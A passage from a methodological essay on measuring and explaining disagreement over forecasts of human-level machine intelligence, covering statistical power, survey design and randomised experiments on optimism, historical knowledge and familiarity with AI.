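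Most of the effects discussed here would be small. A correlation of 0.14 means that a trait explains about 2% of the variance. With the spread assumed above, one standard deviation of the trait would change a 25-year wait by about three years. By a standard approximation, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *ρ* at the 5% level is

*n* = (2.8/arctanh *ρ*)² + 3

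where 2.8 comes from the significance level and the desired chance of success. For a correlation of 0.14, this gives about 400 people. If the trait's scale has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation falls to about 0.11, and the study needs about 665. Testing all three factors with a stricter significance level, to allow for the number of tests, raises the original 400 to about 530.

These figures are for simple correlations. Separating a factor from a confounder usually takes more people, especially if the survey measures the confounder badly. Westfall and Yarkoni ran simulations with latent-variable models to find the sample needed for an 80% chance of success. In these results, the factor and the confounder were strongly related, with a correlation of 0.7:

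| Correlation after controlling for the confounder | Perfect measure of the confounder | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Tens of thousands |

When the confounder was only weakly related to the factor and the outcome, the sample needed to detect a correlation of 0.1 rose only to about 1,000 people, even with a reliability of 0.4. The correlation of 0.4 in the illustration lies between these cases. Familiarity's effect of −0.10 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09 after controlling for optimism, so detecting it would take nearly 900 people if the measures were perfect, and more with realistic measures.

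Interactions are even harder to detect. Detecting the one in the illustration, where historical knowledge weakens the effect of familiarity, would take more than 2,500 people, so the 289 researchers in Zhang and colleagues' regressions would have been far too few. Measurement error is also worse for interactions, because the product of two unrelated scores, each with a reliability of 0.7, has a reliability of only 0.49.

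### A survey that could estimate the model

The following design would take perhaps 20 minutes to complete and would provide the data for each of the models above.

| Part of the survey | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Sample | 2,000 adults drawn at random from the general public; 500 AI researchers, analysed separately |
| Main forecast | The probability that HLMI will exist by 2035 and by 2045 |
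| Whether and when | Whether HLMI will ever exist and, if so, the year by which it has a 50% chance |
| Pace expectation | Dates for five other AI milestones and three developments unrelated to AI |
| General optimism | The six scored statements of the LOT-R, with separate totals for optimism and pessimism |
| Historical knowledge | About ten factual questions on fast and slow technological changes, half of them about AI |
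| Familiarity with AI | Separate measures of use, knowledge of what current systems can do, technical knowledge and research experience |
| Outcome optimism | Whether the person would welcome HLMI |
| Possible confounders | Age, gender, education, country, occupation and skill with probabilities |
| Random assignment | Half of the sample answers the history questions before forecasting and half afterwards |
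| Main analysis | A latent-variable model of the 2045 probability, with the three factors, the confounders and the interaction between general optimism and welcoming HLMI |
| Further analysis | The two-part model, the pace-expectation factor and the shares of explained variance |

Researchers should publish their causal diagram before collecting data, so that they can't choose whether to treat familiarity as a confounder or a mediator after seeing which gives the more interesting result.

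A sample of 2,000 would be large enough to detect quite small effects of each factor. But it would give only about a 70% chance of detecting the interaction between familiarity and historical knowledge, even with perfect measures, so the researchers should treat any result about that interaction as exploratory.

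## Experiments and repeated surveys of the same people

A single survey may not show whether AI use changes people's forecasts or their forecasts lead them to use AI, even if it measures all three influences well. Researchers can learn more by randomly assigning who is exposed to an influence, or by surveying the same people again after the influence has changed.

Suppose a researcher randomly chooses who will spend a month using AI agents. Optimists, programmers and people who already expect HLMI soon will be about equally common in both groups, even if the researcher never measures or considers these traits. Any difference between the groups' forecasts at the end must then come from using the agents or from chance.

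A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, removes only the traits that stay the same. Suppose a person's forecast in round *t* is

log(*years*) = *a*ₜ + *b*₃*F*ₜ + *c* + error

Here *a*ₜ is the effect of news that reaches everybody, *F*ₜ is the person's familiarity with AI at the time, and *c* is everything lasting about her, such as her temperament and where she studied. Subtracting the first round from the second gives

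change in log(*years*) = change in *a* + *b*₃ × change in *F* + change in error

Because lasting traits cancel out, a panel can't estimate the effect of general optimism if people's optimism doesn't change. It also can't remove the effect of anything that changes along with familiarity, such as a new job in AI. Changes are also noisier than levels. If a familiarity scale has a reliability of 0.8 and scores in the two rounds correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the change is only (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.33.

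### Telling people when AI will arrive

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people's views depend on how soon experts expect AI to take over jobs. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

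In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), three of four groups read a date, and which date they read made no meaningful difference to when they expected job losses. People who read about rapid AI progress did predict automation "somewhat sooner", but UC Merced gives no figure for the shift. According to the abstract, shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned than the fourth, but they didn't differ from it on policy.

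Taken separately, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the group without a date. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026. But the 2026 group wasn't significantly less worried than the 2060 group, so the two dates may not have differed in their effect.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups. A large effect would probably have shown up. The absence of one is mild evidence against the idea that people invent their dates on the spot, since someone with no view would have good reason to adopt the date she had just read. But someone who distrusts the experts would also ignore their date.

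Menon and Zhang varied respondents' exposure to other people's forecasts, but not their optimism, history or familiarity. Their experiment might still have helped show whether expecting AI sooner makes people fear it more, which could explain why people who fear AI give earlier dates, if they do. Testing this requires changing people's dates and seeing whether their fears change too. But respondents' dates hardly moved, so the experiment can't show how a real change of mind about timing would affect their fears.

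AI experts' views may be equally hard to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, including a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. One statement was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with at the start. None of the readings changed participants' views significantly.

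Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per group. With so few people, a difference between the groups' final answers had to be huge, about 0.85 standard deviations, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The statement is also a poor measure of timelines, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 may think it worth worrying about now. The null result is less interesting than the objection of one respondent, who dismissed the reading as the kind of extrapolation Kurzweil had made from Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. People who know about earlier forecasts may therefore react differently to a new one.

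### Teaching people to forecast

Randomised tests of forecasting training come closest to an experiment on the use of history. Between 2011 and 2015 a US intelligence research agency paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, gave some of its volunteers a training module that included advice to begin with a reference class. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the module took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the control group across four years.

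They measured accuracy with the Brier score. As *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains, this is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. If someone gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens, the score is

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18

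Lower scores are better. The forecaster would have had to say about 71% or 72% instead of 70% to improve this score by 6% to 11%. The benefit is modest but impressive for an hour's work.

Mellers and colleagues (2014) also found that training improved both calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and resolution (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). Working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also improved both.

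These results carry over to AI timelines only in part. The module taught several things at once, and Chang and colleagues say future work should find out which helped, so the advice about reference classes may have contributed a lot or very little. The questions were also much easier to check. They were typically settled within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. One was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. A forecaster can start with how often governments release such prisoners, and will soon learn whether that worked. With HLMI, choosing the reference class is the hard part, and nobody can yet say who chose well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) similarly say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on the accuracy of long-run risk forecasts is slow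 and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

More accurate forecasts also aren't necessarily earlier or later, since people trained to use reference classes may still choose different classes for AI. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a short course can change how people forecast, but they give no reason to expect a particular change in the dates people predict.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany and gave a random group research-based information about how automation was likely to affect jobs. The information reduced their concerns, but the response depended on what they already believed about the future. A history course might also affect people who expect transformative AI soon differently from those who expect it later.

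### Giving people AI to use

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested the effect of familiarity with generative AI in an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Participants assigned to use generative AI didn't come to see their own jobs as more at risk, but they became more positive about the technology.

Haslberger and colleagues studied economic risk and politics, not timelines, so their results don't show whether using AI changes when people expect transformative AI to arrive. But the results add evidence that familiarity with AI can make people more optimistic about its outcomes, so regressions that control for this optimism may remove part of familiarity's effect on timelines.

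However, a brief online exercise gives people only a little familiarity with AI, and the tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's agents. Even if learning that a chatbot can draft a letter relieves people, watching an agent do a week of their work may not.

### Changing dates through debate

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters could revise their dates for months while they argued with their teammates. Hadshar reports that, for the date of "advanced AI", the standard deviation of forecasters' median years fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. On the question of whether Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts.

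The results for experts are nearly worthless, because only nine AI experts gave a date and only five answered the question about Bostrom. Suppose the nine dates were 2030, 2035, 2040, 2043, 2046, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2070. If only the last expert changed their answer, from 2070 to 2087, the standard deviation would rise by about a third, but the median would still be 2046.

The superforecasters' convergence is more informative, since more than 30 of them gave dates. The standard deviation of their dates fell by 38%, which left 0.62², or about 38%, of the original variance. Four months of debate presumably didn't change anybody's temperament. If temperament affected dates as much after the debate as before, and independently of other influences, it accounted for at most about 38% of the initial variance. This limit is generous, and it doesn't hold if the debate taught people to allow for their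 own optimism. One or two people who gave up very distant dates could also have caused much of the fall.

It isn't clear why the superforecasters converged. They may have shared useful information, as the benefits of teamwork in the political tournaments suggest, or they may have moved towards their teammates to avoid standing out. The organisers could have distinguished between these explanations by showing some forecasters only their teammates' dates and others only the arguments.

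### Asking the same researchers again

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 Expert Survey. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave answers that could be used in a matched comparison. They got the same definition of HLMI and the same version of the question as before. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait rose by about a quarter, from 46 years to 57.

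The change wasn't statistically significant, but a panel of 49 people could easily have missed a real one. If the natural log of people's predicted waits has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between rounds, a panel of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the typical wait only if the rise is at least about 50%.

Even so, three more years of experience didn't clearly lead these researchers to expect HLMI sooner, although researchers had noticed AI's progress. A fresh sample in 2019 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents had said 2059. Yet the fresh sample's date for human-level AI was 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues got when they applied their own method to the 2016 answers. The 2019 definition was less demanding, which should have made the date earlier, so researchers' expectations may have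 shifted slightly later.

People's answers also vary when nothing has happened to change their views. In the survey after the persuasion tournament, about 36% of experts gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 61% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072, a gap too large for two extra years to explain. A panel should therefore ask some people the same question again within a few weeks, to measure how much of a change over several years is just inconsistency.

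### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is larger and more recent. In its 2026 survey the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The scale runs through "technology of the decade" (7), "technology of the century" (8) and "technology of the millennium" (9). These are the average expected levels:

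| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from 264 people who answered both times, so new members can't have caused the change. Most people (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Many of these rises and falls cancel out in the averages.

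A forecast for a fixed year shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because someone who expects to raise her forecast later has a good reason to raise it now. The increase among superforecasters therefore suggests that AI progress surprised them, or that they had been too slow to react to earlier progress. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 points in nine months. That is hard to explain by temperament or by knowledge of electrification, since neither is likely to have changed much in that time.

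However, this question is about the size of AI's effects, not the date of AGI. A person could move from 7 to 8 because she expects AI sooner, or because she expects the same AI to have larger effects. The institute could start measuring how people revise their timelines by asking the same people its 2026 question about the date of AGI again.

### The drop after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the two Expert Survey rounds in which the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The survey can't establish that researchers changed their forecasts because of ChatGPT, though Field cites it as evidence that the release "significantly affected" their views of progress.

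The two rounds had different respondents. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at two conferences, while the 2023 survey went to more than three times as many people in a wider range of specialties. The wider range probably made little difference, since answers from the two original conferences were similar. But because each round surveyed different people, nobody can check whether those who used ChatGPT most were the ones who changed their forecasts.

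There was also no comparison group unaware of ChatGPT, since nearly every AI researcher must have known about it by October 2023. By then they had also seen the release of GPT-4 and a public warning from prominent scientists that AI might cause human extinction. Any of these could have changed the forecast of someone who had never used a chatbot. Many respondents already knew how language models worked, so ChatGPT may have given them new evidence without making them much more familiar with AI.

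Even if ChatGPT caused the whole drop, it might explain none of the disagreement between individuals, because news that moves everyone's forecast ten years earlier leaves the spread unchanged.

A panel that had recorded each person's use of AI would have provided a better test. Suppose the typical forecast fell from 30 years away to 20 among people who took up ChatGPT, and from 30 to 25 among those who didn't. News that reached both groups would explain five years of the fall among users, and use could explain the other five. This assumes that the two groups' forecasts would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if people took up ChatGPT because they were already becoming more excited about AI. Random assignment removes the need for that assumption.

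### One experiment for each influence

The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations is about

2 × (2.8/*d*)²

For a difference of 0.2, this gives roughly 400 people per group. If log waits have a standard deviation of 1, that is the difference between a typical wait of 25 years and one of about 20.5. Asking for forecasts both before and after the experiment would reduce the number to about 200 per group, if the two forecasts had a correlation of 0.7. But some people would stick to their first answer to look consistent, so researchers should ask only a random half of each group beforehand.

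An experiment could test how a course on technological history affects people's forecasts. One group would take four one-hour lessons on fast and slow technological changes, including failed predictions about AI and advances that forecasters underestimated. A second group would learn only about delays and failures, and a third would spend the same amount of time on an unrelated subject, such as the history of painting. Comparing the first and third groups would show how balanced knowledge of history affects forecasts, and comparing the first and second would show how much the effect depends on the choice of examples.

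Everyone would estimate, immediately and again three months later, the probability that HLMI will exist by 2045 and the probability that AI will have transformed the economy by then. The researchers should compare the spread of the answers as well as the averages. If each group had 400 people and the answers roughly followed a bell curve, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a standard deviation 13% smaller in one group than in another.

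Researchers would recruit people who hardly use AI and give a random half of them a month's paid subscription to a current AI agent, to use for several tasks a week from their own work. The others would get a subscription of equal value to something unrelated. A third group could use a weaker free chatbot, to show whether any change in forecasts comes from using AI at all or from seeing what the best systems can do.

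Some participants won't follow their instructions. If 80% of the agent group use the agents and 20% of the control group use similar ones on their own, the difference between the groups shrinks to 60% of the true effect, so the study would need about 1,100 people per group. Excluding participants who didn't follow instructions would be worse, because keen users would again be over-represented. The experiment would also cover only one kind of familiarity, and researchers would have to repeat it as the agents improved.

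**Vignettes about a better or worse outcome.** This experiment would test whether wanting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changes people's forecasts of it. All participants would read the same description of what HLMI could do and the same evidence about AI progress. One group would then read that the gains will be widely shared, and the other that most people will lose their income and get little in return. Both groups would estimate the probability of HLMI by 2045. The stories should differ only in who benefits, because a story about dangerous machines might also suggest that governments will slow AI down. In Krizan and Windschitl's review, the average effect of wanting an outcome in natural settings was 0.20 standard deviations, so 400 people per group would be just enough to detect an effect of that size.

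This last experiment assigns people a wish, not general optimism. General optimism is the hardest of the three influences to assign. Researchers can teach people history in an afternoon or give them AI agents for a month, but reading a cheerful story won't change a temperament that has lasted for years. Imagining a bright future for ten minutes might lift people's mood, but if their forecasts then changed, the cause could be either the mood or the future they had pictured. A programme long enough to make people lastingly more optimistic would probably also change their health, friendships and how much they try new things, including AI. Making people lastingly more pessimistic would be unethical.

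Researchers can still combine the vignettes with a measure of optimism that people complete several days earlier. If general optimists expect good things early and bad things late, optimism scores should correlate positively with the probability people give HLMI in the group that reads the good story, and negatively in the group that reads the bad story. If the scale measured optimism without error, 400 people per group would be enough to detect slopes of 0.1 and −0.1. With a reliability of 0.6, the study would need about 650 per group. Optimism wouldn't be randomly assigned, so a related trait such as good health or a secure income could produce the same pattern, and the researchers would have to measure those traits too.
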